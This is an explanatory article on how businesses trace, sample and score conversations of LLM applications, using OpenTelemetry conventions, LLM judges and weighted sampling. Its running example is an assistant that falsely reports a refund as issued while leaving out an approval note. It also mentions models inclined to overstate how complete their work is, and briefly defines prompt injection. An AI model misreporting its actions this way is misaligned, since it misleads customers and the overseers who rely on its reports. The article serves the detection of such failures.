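# LLM observability and online evaluation: how businesses detect failures in the language-model applications they run

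## What the tooling is and what it is asked to detect

LLM observability means recording what an application built on a large language model (LLM) does while real people use it, and searching those records for faults. An LLM is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. Online evaluation automatically scores the application's conversations with real users. Businesses often combine both with guardrails, checks that can stop a message or an action before it takes effect. Much of the method comes from monitoring ordinary software, where most serious faults produce an error or a delay, but many faults in language-model applications produce neither.

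Suppose a retailer's assistant handles 100,000 conversations a week about orders and refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The assistant looks up the order, finds the returns policy, works out that the kettle qualifies, and replies that the refund has been issued. But it never sent the refund instruction to the payment system. The server returned a success code, the reply took the usual two seconds, and nothing went into the error log, because every step that ran had run correctly. The dashboards would look the same if the assistant had sent the instruction, received a success code from the payment system with a note that a manager must approve the refund, and left the note out of its reply.

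Engineers call this a silent failure because it raises no error and the dashboards still look healthy. The narrower term is false success, which means that an agent reports a task as done when the system's records show otherwise. Researchers now study false successes in their own right.

Ordinary monitoring software counts errors, measures delays and raises an alert when either crosses a threshold. This works when the text on the screen depends on the event it describes. On a conventional returns page, for example, the code displays "refund issued" only after the payment system confirms the transfer. A language model composes its reply from the conversation so far, so it can write "refund issued" when no transfer has happened, unless the deployer has made that message depend on the payment system's confirmation.

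An agent is an application in which the model chooses steps and carries them out with tools, such as an order database. In *Agent System Operations*, a review of research on running agents, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that searching logs for abnormal patterns cannot by itself find failures such as a badly invented plan, and that an agent can finish a task without succeeding at it. Their example is a coding agent whose build process runs to the end but produces a program full of bugs.

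Operations teams still need error counts. In Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which uses records from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, 2% of calls to language models returned an error in March 2026. Almost a third of those errors came from rate limits, the caps on how many requests a customer may send. A month earlier, the error rate was 5%, and rate limits caused 60% of the errors. But the error rate doesn't measure whether the responses to the other 98% of calls were correct. If the retailer's assistant wrongly announced a refund in one conversation out of 500, the error rate would not change, but 200 customers a week would be waiting for money that wasn't coming.

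### The parts and how they fit together

The retailer is the deployer, the business that runs an application on a language model. The model provider trains the model and sells access to it. A tooling vendor supplies the software for tracing, scoring or dashboards, though many deployers write some of this themselves.

When the customer writes about the kettle, the application opens a trace, the full record of that request or conversation. The trace consists of spans, one for each step. Here the spans would cover the first model call, which produces a request to look up the order, then the tool call to the order database, the search of the policy documents, and the model call that produces the reply. A span typically holds the step's start and end times, its status and, if the deployer has chosen to store them, its input and output text.

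A guardrail checks the reply before the application sends it. Guardrails run during the request and can block or change an input, an output or an action. In this example, the guardrail looks for card numbers and abusive language, finds neither, and lets the reply through. If it had blocked or changed the reply, the log would contain a record of that event, called a guardrail trigger.

Some minutes later, a scoring job selects the conversation from the week's traffic and passes it to an LLM judge, a language model instructed to score another model's output against written criteria. This is online evaluation, which can also happen during the conversation. The criteria might cover courtesy, relevance and agreement with the returns policy. The kettle conversation could earn full marks on all of them, since none requires the judge to check the payment records.

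If somebody does find the fault, an engineer rewrites the model's instructions and tests the new version on a fixed set of conversations before releasing it. This offline evaluation covers only the cases the engineers thought of or had already met. Datadog's analysts also point out that after release, a change of model, prompt or document retrieval can alter failure rates without an obvious change in the code. Vendors have started to combine offline and online evaluation. According to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026), Datadog now lets engineers compare versions of an agent on live traffic as well as on prepared test sets.

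### Where the tooling came from

Tracing predates language-model applications. As companies split large programs into many small services, they used application performance monitoring to follow each request through those services and find where it slowed down or failed. Site reliability engineering added numerical targets for a service and alerts when it missed them. Monitoring of machine-learning models came next, as part of MLOps, and added checks for drift, the gradual movement of a model's inputs or outputs away from what its builders had tested. The newest tooling mainly had to add a way to score free text. A card-fraud model produces a score, and the bank usually learns eventually whether the payment was fraudulent, but a shopping assistant produces paragraphs, and often nobody records whether they were true. Wang and colleagues describe the latest step as AgentOps, the operation of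 agents, whose faults can lie in reasoning or tool use as well as in infrastructure.

Several kinds of company offer these tools. General monitoring suites, such as those of Datadog, Splunk, Dynatrace and Grafana Labs, have added views of model calls to their dashboards. Companies that make frameworks for building agents also sell tracing and evaluation tools, as LangChain does with LangSmith. Specialist vendors concentrate on scoring and guardrails. Model providers offer their own evaluation tools, and Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that use of OpenAI's rose from 31% to 59% of respondents between VentureBeat's July and August surveys. The two surveys had different respondents, which probably explains part of the rise. The boundaries between these categories are also shifting. For example, Splunk has announced that its owner,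 Cisco, completed the purchase of Galileo, a specialist in evaluations and real-time guardrails.

The tooling also includes software that businesses build in-house. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), a vendor's survey of 95 engineering leaders with agents in live use, found that most relied on custom-built methods to check accuracy. Fewer than one in three were satisfied with their observability and guardrail products.

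### The failures it is meant to find

Wang and colleagues sort agent failures by whether they arise inside one agent or between several. Sorting them by what goes wrong for the customer or the firm is more useful to a deployer deciding what to look for, because that largely determines which records someone has to read.

- Operational faults. Calls fail, time out, hit a rate limit or cost far more than expected. Agents can also fail to stop: Wang and colleagues describe one that keeps delegating its task to further agents until it reaches a system limit. Conventional monitoring is good at most of this.
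- Wrong or ungrounded statements. The assistant promises a 60-day return window when the policy allows 30. A statement is ungrounded if nothing in the documents or records available to the application supports it. It can also be grounded and wrong, if the policy document is out of date. The common word for invented content is hallucination, but researchers define it variously as a claim that contradicts known facts, a reply unrelated to the request, or an uncertain answer in a confident tone. A check for one of these can miss the others.
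- Breaches of the firm's procedures. The assistant refunds the right amount to the right person without first verifying who that person is. The outcome is fine and the final message reads well, so a reviewer needs the rules and the order of the steps. Actions beyond the assistant's permissions belong here as well, including those that an attacker provokes with prompt injection, meaning text planted in the input for the model to follow as an instruction.
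- Errors of memory across turns. A customer asks at the start for store credit, and 20 messages later the assistant offers a refund to the card. Many agents keep only a sliding window of recent text, which can drop an early instruction, and models may also overlook material in the middle of a long input even when it is all there. Each message can look sound alone, so the whole conversation has to be in view.
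- Wrong or unreported actions. The assistant refunds the wrong order, refunds one twice, or cancels a delivery without mentioning it. The kettle case belongs here: the assistant reported an action that never took place. Finding these failures reliably means comparing the conversation with the firm's own records of orders and payments.
- Tendencies of the model itself. A model may be inclined to give way to customers who insist, or to describe its work as more complete than it is. Any single instance looks like an ordinary mistake, and the pattern appears only over many conversations. Other deployers of the same model may have the same problem without knowing it, which is partly why information has to move between firms, a subject that the US standards agency NIST takes up in its report on monitoring deployed systems.

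One conversation can contain several of these. The false refund message is both a wrong statement and a misreported action, and if the model makes the same claim across many kinds of task, it is also evidence of a tendency. A deployer who classifies it only as a wrong statement may respond by improving the policy documents, which would not help the customer with the broken kettle.

### How widely businesses use it

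The most quoted figures come from LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a public survey that received 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025. Of the organizations represented, 89% had some form of observability for their agents, and 62% had tracing detailed enough to inspect individual steps and tool calls. Only 52.4% ran offline evaluations, and 37.3% ran online ones. Among respondents with agents already in production, 94% had some observability and 44.8% ran online evaluations, so at least 49% of that group had observability without online evaluation.

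Those numbers probably run high for business as a whole, because LangChain sells tracing software and its survey probably reached many of its own users. Some 63% of respondents worked in technology, and 49% worked at companies with fewer than 100 people. For *AI in observability in 2026* (2026), Grafana Labs surveyed more than 1,300 people who work in observability generally, between October 2025 and January 2026. Only 14% used observability of LLM applications for production workloads, up from 5% a year earlier, while the share who said it was not on their radar fell from 42% to 29%. The two surveys probably differ largely because LangChain's respondents mostly build agents, whereas many of Grafana's may have had no LLM application to monitor. Grafana Labs also says its statistic on LLM observability is probably the least reliable in its survey, because the field was changing so quickly.

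A newer survey is more informative about what firms can do with the tooling once they have it. For its *State of Observability 2026*, Splunk questioned 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff in ten countries. *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 87% called monitoring AI a priority, but 56% could not measure qualities such as how good a model's responses were. On hallucinations, 85% thought visibility important and 58% considered themselves effective at it. If everybody answered both questions, at least 14% claimed to see hallucinations well while being unable to measure response quality, so the 58% may be too high. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports two more findings from the survey that help to explain the shortfall. About half of respondents had observability tools that were not designed to monitor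 AI, and 38% worked in organizations that had not decided which team is responsible for a misbehaving agent. All of these figures are based on staff's opinions of their own systems, and Splunk sells products for this problem.

In the most careful academic study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, then narrowed the survey to 86 systems in production or pilot use. They conclude that deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation, with 74% using it, 52% using LLM judges and 42% using rules. Respondents could choose several methods, and only 31 answered the question, so these percentages represent about 23, 16 and 13 systems. The interviews are stronger evidence for the conclusion. Engineers described agents that propose an action and experts who approve it, and every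 interviewed team with an LLM judge also used human review. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and warn against reading the results as fixed estimates of prevalence.

Human checking on that scale would be impractical for the retailer. At two minutes per conversation, reading all 100,000 would take about 3,300 hours each week, the work of more than 80 full-time staff. The retailer could have people read a small share and check the rest automatically, or rely more on testing before release.

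Testing before release misses some failures. In the August 2026 survey that Plumb reported, 61% of respondents whose organizations test before deployment said that, in the previous 12 months, at least one agent or feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that reached customers. The sample was 140 self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members, and a single failure in the year was enough for a respondent to count toward the 61%. The figure also excludes failures that nobody noticed.

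## Recording what the application did

When a failure gets past the tests and reaches a customer, the deployer's main evidence is what the application recorded at the time. Rerunning the conversation is a poor substitute because the model may write a different reply, and the order and payment records will have changed.

### The trace of a false refund

In the version of the kettle case where the assistant left out the payment system's note about a manager's approval, the trace is a tree. The top span covers the assistant's whole turn, and its six child spans cover the steps in order. The values here are illustrative.

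| Span | Input | Output | Tokens in / out | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole turn (`invoke_agent`) | Customer's message about the kettle | "Your refund has been issued" | 5,870 / 135 | 2.0 s |
| Model call (`chat`) | Deployer's instructions and the message | Request to look up the order | 1,150 / 35 | 0.5 s |
| Order lookup (`execute_tool`) | Order number | One kettle, $40, delivered three days ago | n/a | 0.1 s |
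| Policy search (`retrieval`) | "Damaged item refund" | Damaged items qualify within 30 days | n/a | 0.1 s |
| Model call (`chat`) | All of the above | Request to refund $40 | 2,300 / 40 | 0.5 s |
| Refund (`execute_tool`) | Order number, $40 | Success; awaiting manager's approval | n/a | 0.2 s |
| Model call (`chat`) | All of the above | "Your refund has been issued" | 2,420 / 60 | 0.6 s |

Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token. The input grows with each model call because the application resends the conversation so far, including tool results. Each call also has two model names, the one the application requested and the one the provider used. They can differ when a general name stands for a series of dated versions. If false refunds began on a particular Tuesday, the second name could show whether the model had changed that day.

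All seven spans ended without an error. Only the result field of the refund call exposes the failure, because the approval note in it contradicts the message to the customer. Without that field, an investigator would see that the assistant found the right order and policy, asked for the right amount and got an answer in a fifth of a second. The investigator would naturally conclude that the retailer had paid and that the customer should ask the bank. An engineer might spend a day looking for a fault in the payment system, which had worked as designed.

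The same field helps locate the fault. The note was in the result, which shows that the model left it out, so the fix belongs in the model's instructions or in how the application composes refund messages. If the payment system had returned only a success code, the model could not have known about the approval, and the fix would belong in the refund tool. The note also appears in the input of the last model call, so a deployer that stores complete model inputs has a second copy.

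In the simpler version of the case, the assistant never called the refund tool, so the trace would have only four child spans. An investigator could notice the missing refund span without reading any text. But the missing span is evidence that the tool wasn't called only if the application produces a span for every tool call. In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Datadog engineer Groves (2026) describes a tracing library that stored tool calls as fields of the parent span. Its traces would have no separate refund span even if the assistant had called the tool.

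### The OpenTelemetry conventions

The span names in the table come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides common formats and software for traces, metrics and logs. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for the things a program records. According to Groves, several tracing projects began inventing their own names for language-model data in 2023, and a group within OpenTelemetry formed in early 2024 to write common ones.

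OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover model calls, document retrieval and tool calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add spans for creating and running an agent. The set is still growing; according to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.40 of the conventions added the retrieval span and version 1.41 added a span for whole workflows.

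Each span has attributes, which are named fields that are required, recommended or opt-in. For a model call, the kind of operation and the provider are required, and so is a conversation identifier if the software has one. Token counts and the name of the model that replied are recommended. A tool span should have the tool's name and an identifier for the call. The software records opt-in fields only if the deployer asks for them. These include the tool's arguments and result, the users' messages, the model's replies, the deployer's instructions and the text of document searches.

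With the default settings, the kettle trace would lack the result of the refund call and the second copy of that result in the last model call. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes what remains as metadata, such as model names, token counts and durations. Holloran's developer guide, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (December 2026), gives the setting's default value as `NO_CONTENT`.

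OpenTelemetry's reasons are the cost of storing long texts, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. It offers deployers three patterns:

- Record no text. This is the default.
- Put the text on the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this best where volume is manageable and either privacy rules do not apply or the storage complies with them, as in testing before release.
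- Store the text elsewhere and put a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with a lot of traffic or sensitive data.

Under the last pattern, the retailer's engineers could see the timing of every refund, but only a few people could open the customers' messages. When OpenTelemetry published this advice, it had not yet settled on a common format for the reference, so one product might not be able to read references written by another.

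The conventions also include an evaluation event, which attaches a score to the operation being evaluated. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* require the name of the measure and provide fields for a number, a label and an explanation. The label is needed because a score of 1 can mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. If an LLM judge found that the kettle reply agreed with the returns policy, that result would appear under the last model call, one step away from the approval note. Boyu Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the event only carries a score, which an evaluator still has to produce. The event's published fields also do not include the judge's model or the version of its instructions, so a deployer would have to add both to learn whether scores fell because the assistant got worse or because the judge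 changed.

The project's own pages do not support a June 2026 report by Business Tech Navigator, a technology site, that the OpenTelemetry group had released a stable specification of the conventions. Those pages gave the status as "Development" before the conventions moved to their own repository, which OpenTelemetry (2026) created on 5 May. Boyu Wang dates the move itself to June, and on 21 August found the Development label still in place and no official release. Holloran found everything in the new repository still under that label on 4 December. The old address now has only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, that the project no longer maintains the page there.

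The label means that field names can still change. Version 1.37, for example, replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Groves warns that when an application uses one name and a dashboard queries another, the dashboard shows zeros and no error. Groves also lists products that convert the standard names into their own, and one that sends every number as text. The ranking is the personal opinion of an engineer at a competing vendor, but a deployer can check any of it by opening a raw span.

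Fields with the same name can measure different things. Providers often store, or cache, text that an application sends repeatedly, and charge less for reading it again. Holloran points out that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes cached tokens and Anthropic's does not, so copying both numbers into one chart will make Anthropic calls look almost free. Timings can also mislead. If a call fails and the software retries it successfully outside the span, the trace shows one fast call.

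### Recording inside the application or at its boundary

Most of this assumes instrumentation inside the application, meaning code that writes a span as each step runs. This code can directly access the conversation, the tool call and the connection between them, but it takes a lot of work to write. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes finding places to attach the code in each framework, mapping the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result and updating it as the framework changes. The project has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the final code.

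The alternative is to intercept traffic at a boundary. A gateway is a server through which a company routes its calls to models. A gateway between the retailer's application and its model provider would receive all three model calls. If it stored their text, it would have the approval note, because the application sends the note to the model in the last call. But it would not record the application's exchanges with the payment system. If a bug made the application report success to the model without contacting the payment system, the gateway's record would look like that of an ordinary refund. Boyu Wang, writing for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, acknowledges much the same limit, noting that tools and document searches that run within the application need instrumentation there, as do calls that bypass the gateway.

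Interception can also happen on the network or in the operating system. AgentSight, a research system, uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the Linux operating system. It reads model traffic as it passes through the encryption software and monitors the agent's actions on the machine. Such a probe could show whether the retailer's application had contacted the payment system, even if the application's own log were wrong. But if several customers were asking for refunds at once, someone would still have to work out which conversation each connection belonged to.

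*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, includes AgentSight among the systems it compares. It finds that most approaches record from inside the application, and it cites only two that combine this with evidence from the application's boundary. The retailer could approximate this combination with little work by recording spans inside the application and keeping the payment system's own log, with the same order number in both.

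### What agent logs usually contain

The survey also gives the broadest account of what agent logs contain, although its findings on logging come from comparing 16 of the 90 studies. Wang, Sun and colleagues find that the approaches they compared commonly record inputs, outputs, timings and similar measurements, and the context that connects one step to the next. The approaches record reasoning, permissions and exchanges between agents less consistently. The survey cites five studies that have begun to preserve reasoning or permissions, and four that record some form of communication or handoff between agents.

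They explain that software can copy an input or a duration directly from a running program, but someone has to make the reasoning or the permission available and attach it to the right action. Handoffs between two agents are also difficult to record, because the log must show which agent delegated what to the other as well as what each one did.

The 16 studies describe research systems, so commercial products may record a different mix of information. But OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's standard list of attributes for this area, also has no field for what an agent had permission to do, although it has one for the number of tokens used for reasoning. In the kettle case, a permission record could have shown that the assistant could request a $40 refund but not complete one. That would have given an investigator reason to doubt the reply, even without the result of the refund call.

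Later analysis can fill such gaps only by inference. Watson, another system in the survey, uses an agent's inputs and outputs to reconstruct reasoning the agent might have followed. Wang, Sun and colleagues distinguish this from reasoning the agent produced. The difference is important in an incident investigation because a reconstruction is a hypothesis about the failure and can't also serve as evidence for that hypothesis.

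### Choices that delete evidence

Some evidence is missing because nobody thought to record it. Deployers, their staff and their suppliers also leave some out on purpose, usually for legitimate reasons.

**Switching off content capture.** Customers type addresses, complaints and sometimes medical details into a chat, and Holloran suspects that a tracing vendor's access controls are often looser than those on the deployer's database. Storing none of this text removes that exposure, but it also hides every failure that depends on the wording, including a wrong return window, a forgotten request for store credit and the false refund. Timeouts and rate limits are still recorded, so the dashboards can look full of data. Storing only selected fields may be enough to catch some failures. The result of the refund call contains a status and an approval note but no personal details, so the retailer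 could store it for every refund and discard the customers' messages.

**Redaction.** Software can remove names, card numbers and order numbers before it stores a conversation, which limits the harm if the stored data leaks. But if it replaces every order number with the same placeholder, nobody can tell from the trace that the assistant refunded the wrong order, or match the conversation to a payment. Replacing each number with its own consistent code preserves the match but protects privacy less, since anyone who has the key can reverse the code. Truncating long messages also removes information, but less selectively. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow both filtering and truncation. In a long conversation, the missing text may include an early instruction that the assistant later failed to follow.

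Deleting traces early reduces the data that could leak, and a deployer has little reason to keep most routine conversations. But the people affected by a silent failure may take weeks to notice it. If a retailer deletes traces after 14 days, and a customer discovers a missing refund on a monthly card statement, the trace may be gone before the customer complains. Slow changes in a model's behavior are also hard to establish without older conversations for comparison. OpenTelemetry sets no retention period, as Boyu Wang notes, so the deployer has to choose one. The retailer could vary the period by event, for example by keeping any conversation that mentions a refund until the payment system confirms the transfer.

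**Sub-agents outside the trace.** An assistant may hand part of a task to another agent, sometimes one run by another company. For the second agent's spans to join the same trace, the first must pass along the trace's identifier, and the second must use it and share its records. Suppose the retailer's assistant delegates refunds to a payment company's agent, which replies "done". The approval note then exists only in the payment company's log. Groves observes that one layer that doesn't follow the conventions breaks the whole trace. The payment company has good reason to keep its log private, because sharing a full trace would put customers' financial details in another firm's systems and might reveal how the payment company checks for fraud. It could still return a structured status, such as "awaiting approval", without sharing the rest of the log.

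**Employees' personal accounts.** A member of the retailer's service team might paste a complaint into a chatbot on a personal account and send the customer whatever comes back. No trace exists, because the retailer's own software wasn't involved. If the reply promises a refund that the policy doesn't allow, the retailer's records show only an ordinary message from a member of staff. The retailer can't count these cases, so its failure rates cover only the official assistant. Network monitoring can detect that a work computer connected to a chatbot's website, but not what happens on an employee's own phone. Reading the content would mean reading private conversations too, which is a serious intrusion and legally risky in many places. Providing an approved assistant that staff like using is probably a better way to get these conversations into a trace.

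Many current models produce reasoning text before they reply, but deployers mostly can't record it because providers withhold it. OpenAI calls this text internal reasoning tokens and doesn't expose it in raw form, though a deployer can request a summary and can receive an encrypted copy to send back with the next turn. Vercel, which runs a gateway, documents how to request these summaries with GPT-6 Astra.

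Anthropic similarly returns at most a summary of Claude's reasoning. The full version comes back as an encrypted signature, which developers return unchanged in later turns. Developers can choose whether to receive the summary, and the default depends on the model. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* lists no summary as the default for Claude Mythos Preview. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs of Anthropic's coding agent to inspect its reasoning and finding a 600-character signature and no text.

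Requested reasoning summaries can also be missing. In an OpenAI forum thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced a fault that left summaries empty on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 under one setting. An earlier thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, described omissions by o3 as expected under some conditions, particularly when the request included tools. Agents' requests nearly always include tools. A deployer that relies on summaries should count how many arrive empty.

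One argument for withholding a model's reasoning is privacy, since the reasoning may repeat personal details that the final reply leaves out. Providers also have a commercial reason to withhold it, because rivals can train their own models on another model's output (distillation). Anthropic cites illicit distillation as a reason it now rejects requests that return a reasoning block with altered messages around it.

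Whether the retailer needs the model's reasoning depends on the question. The result of the refund call is enough to show that the refund message was false. The reasoning would help explain why the model left out the approval note. The model might have overlooked the note, or its reasoning might include a line about keeping the customer happy, which would point to a tendency likely to recur in other tasks. A summary of the reasoning may omit that line. Even the full text would not be conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer, so the retailer would still have to look for the same omission in other conversations.

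## Choosing which conversations to score

Once the retailer stores its traces, it has to decide how many of the week's 100,000 conversations to score, and by what method. It can run code checks on all of them, because they don't call a model and so cost almost nothing. A code check is a short program that tests for something definite, such as a card number in a reply, or a message announcing a refund in a trace with no refund call. An LLM judge costs more because it has to process the whole conversation along with the scoring criteria, and the retailer pays for every token.

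Deployers therefore usually run judges on a sample. In the console for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the default is 10% of sessions, and the deployer can choose anything from 0.01% to 100%, according to *Create online evaluation*. AWS's *SamplingConfig* describes the setting as a way to manage evaluation volume and costs. The setting is easy to misread, since a rate of 1.0 in one of AWS's code samples means 1%, and an engineer who took it to mean all traffic would score a hundredth of what they intended.

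### What judging costs

Suppose the judge receives 5,000 tokens per conversation for the messages, tool results and criteria, and writes 300 tokens in reply. Judging every conversation would then take 500 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens a week. The table uses the standard prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, as of late November and early December 2026.

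| Judge | Price per million tokens, in / out | 2% of traffic, per week | All traffic, per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1.30 | $65 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $26 | $1,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $52 | $2,600 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $104 | $5,200 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $130 | $6,500 |

Anthropic charges half price for batches of work that can wait, which suits scoring conversations after they end. However, these figures are for one judge. Ten judges, the most AWS allows in one configuration, would cost up to $65,000 a week if they used GPT-6 Astra to score all traffic.

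The lowest costs in the table only recently became possible. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was cutting the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80%. Judging all of the retailer's traffic with that model would have cost about $680 a week before the cut and $136 after it. In April, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) wrote in *Signals* that running a judge on every conversation was too expensive at scale. That is no longer true for a retailer of this size using a cheap judge, though it may still be true for the strongest models or much heavier traffic.

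Staff time is harder to cut. If a judge flagged 2% of all conversations, reading those at two minutes each would take about 67 hours a week. Each judge also needs at least 100 labeled examples and weekly maintenance, according to hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide based on courses for engineers and product managers. So the retailer might reasonably run a cheap judge on every conversation but still need to choose a sample for the expensive judge and the human readers.

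### What a random sample is likely to contain

Suppose *k* conversations in a week contain a certain failure, and the retailer selects each conversation with probability *s*. The sample misses a given one of the *k* with probability 1 − *s* and misses all of them with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*, so it contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

If a failure occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, the number of failing conversations, *k*, is about 10 in every 100,000. A 2% random sample of those 100,000 has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98^10) of including at least one of them.

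| How common the failure is | Cases per week | Chance that a 2% sample contains one | Weeks for a 2% sample to reach 95% | Chance that a 10% sample contains one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 500 | 200 | 98% | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50 | 64% | 3 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 18% | 15 | 65% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2% | 149 | 10% |

A 2% sample is good enough for a common fault, such as the false refund in one conversation out of 500. But the failure that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations would have affected about 150 customers by the fifteenth week. These are best cases, because they assume that the judge recognizes the failure and that somebody looks at the result.

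Suppose the week's sample of 2,000 conversations contains no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, a random sample of *n* conversations contains no failures with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after *n* conversations with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

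For 2,000 conversations the limit is 0.15%, so a sample with no failures is compatible with up to 150 failures a week. Reading 100 random conversations, about the number that hamel.dev suggests for each review cycle, is a sensible way to learn what kinds of failure exist. But finding no failures in those 100 rules out only rates above 3%, or 3,000 conversations a week, so it is very weak evidence that a rare failure is absent. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the retailer would need 30,000 conversations with no failures, which again takes 15 weeks of sampling at 2%.

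### Looking where failures are likely

Most conversations in a random sample are routine. The retailer can improve its chance of finding a rare failure on the same budget if it knows roughly which conversations are likely to contain it. Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups and draws a set number from each. If 10,000 of the week's conversations concern refunds, and the retailer draws 1,000 of the 2,000 it scores from that group, each refund conversation has a 10% chance of being selected. For a failure that occurs ten times a week and only in refund conversations, the chance that the sample includes at least one case rises from 18% under simple random sampling to 65%. If the retailer has guessed wrong and the failure occurs only in the other 90,000 conversations, the chance falls to about 11%.

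Signal-driven sampling instead selects conversations that show signs of trouble, such as tool errors, unusual length, repeated questions, handovers to staff and complaints. Chen and colleagues at the cloud company DigitalOcean tested the idea on τ-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers deal with airline and retail agents. They drew 100 conversations at random, 100 with at least ten customer messages, and 100 using a combination of signals that software can detect without calling a model. Three annotators, who did not know how each conversation had been chosen, judged whether it gave a developer a plausible idea for improving the agent.

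| Result | Random | Long conversations | Signals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful to a developer | 54% | 74% | 82% |
| Useful, retail conversations only | 35% | 66% | 78% |
| Agent failed the task | 37% | 70% | 52% |
| Useful, after adjusting to the random sample's mix of failures and successes | 54% | 63% | 78% |

Both targeted methods clearly beat random selection on usefulness, but the overall difference between them could be due to chance. The crude length rule found more failed tasks. The signals were better at finding flaws, such as policy violations, in conversations where the agent completed the task.

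The retailer may not see gains this large. The customers in the study were simulated, and more than a third of the randomly chosen conversations were failures, far more than a working shop assistant should produce. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their signals will miss a conversation that is fluent, unremarkable and wrong. The kettle conversation fits that description, since it was short, no tool returned an error, and the customer probably said thank you. Their system counts thanks as a sign of success, so it might select the conversation as an example of good service. This is a strong reason to follow hamel.dev's advice and keep some random traces in every batch.

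### Correcting the estimated rate

A signal-driven sample overstates how often the assistant fails, because the retailer selected conversations that were more likely to contain failures. In this invented week, 10% of the 5,000 conversations with a signal contain a failure, compared with 1% of the other 95,000.

| | With a signal | Without a signal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
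| Real failures | 500 | 950 | 1,450 |
| Conversations sampled | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Failures in the sample | 150 | 5 | 155 |
| Weight of each sampled conversation | 3.33 | 190 | |
| Weighted failures | 500 | 950 | 1,450 |

A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 29 failures, so using the signals gave engineers five times as many to study. But the sample's raw failure rate, 155 out of 2,000 or 7.75%, overstates the true rate of 1.45%. The raw rate also depends on how many conversations come from each group. If the retailer took 1,000 from each group the following week, the raw rate would drop to 5.5%, and a manager might mistake the drop for an improvement.

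The retailer can correct for this by weighting each conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection. It sampled 1,500 of the 5,000 conversations with a signal, so each of those stands for 3.33 conversations. Each of the 500 it sampled without a signal stands for 190. Adding up the weighted failures gives 1,450, the right answer. This only works if the retailer records the chance of selection when it samples, and if every conversation had some chance of selection. If it had sampled only conversations with a signal, no weighting could have recovered 950 of the 1,450 failures.

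Pinterest has run a system of this kind every day for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with the risk rating an existing safety model gives it. A language model labels the selected items, and the estimate corrects for the uneven sampling by dividing each item's contribution by its chance of selection. The risk rating is never used as a label, so errors in it make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. A small constant in the formula keeps every item's chance above zero, and items without a rating get a typical one, so new content can still be selected.

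A weighted estimate is still noisy. In the retailer's sample, five conversations account for 950 of the estimated failures. If the sample had contained seven such failures, the estimated rate would have been 1.83%, and with three it would have been 1.07%. Because of this noise, Pinterest's dashboards show an effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted observations that would give an equally precise estimate. The retailer's 2,000 conversations have an effective sample size of about 550. To track the rate, the retailer could draw a second, random sample, which would cost $1.30 a week to score with the cheapest judge.

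### Feedback from customers

Customers also pick out conversations through their feedback. *What is LLM Observability and LLM Monitoring?*, a guide from Langfuse, which makes open-source tracing software, distinguishes explicit feedback, such as thumbs up or down, star ratings and comments, from implicit feedback, such as retrying a request. Langfuse's software attaches both to the trace as scores.

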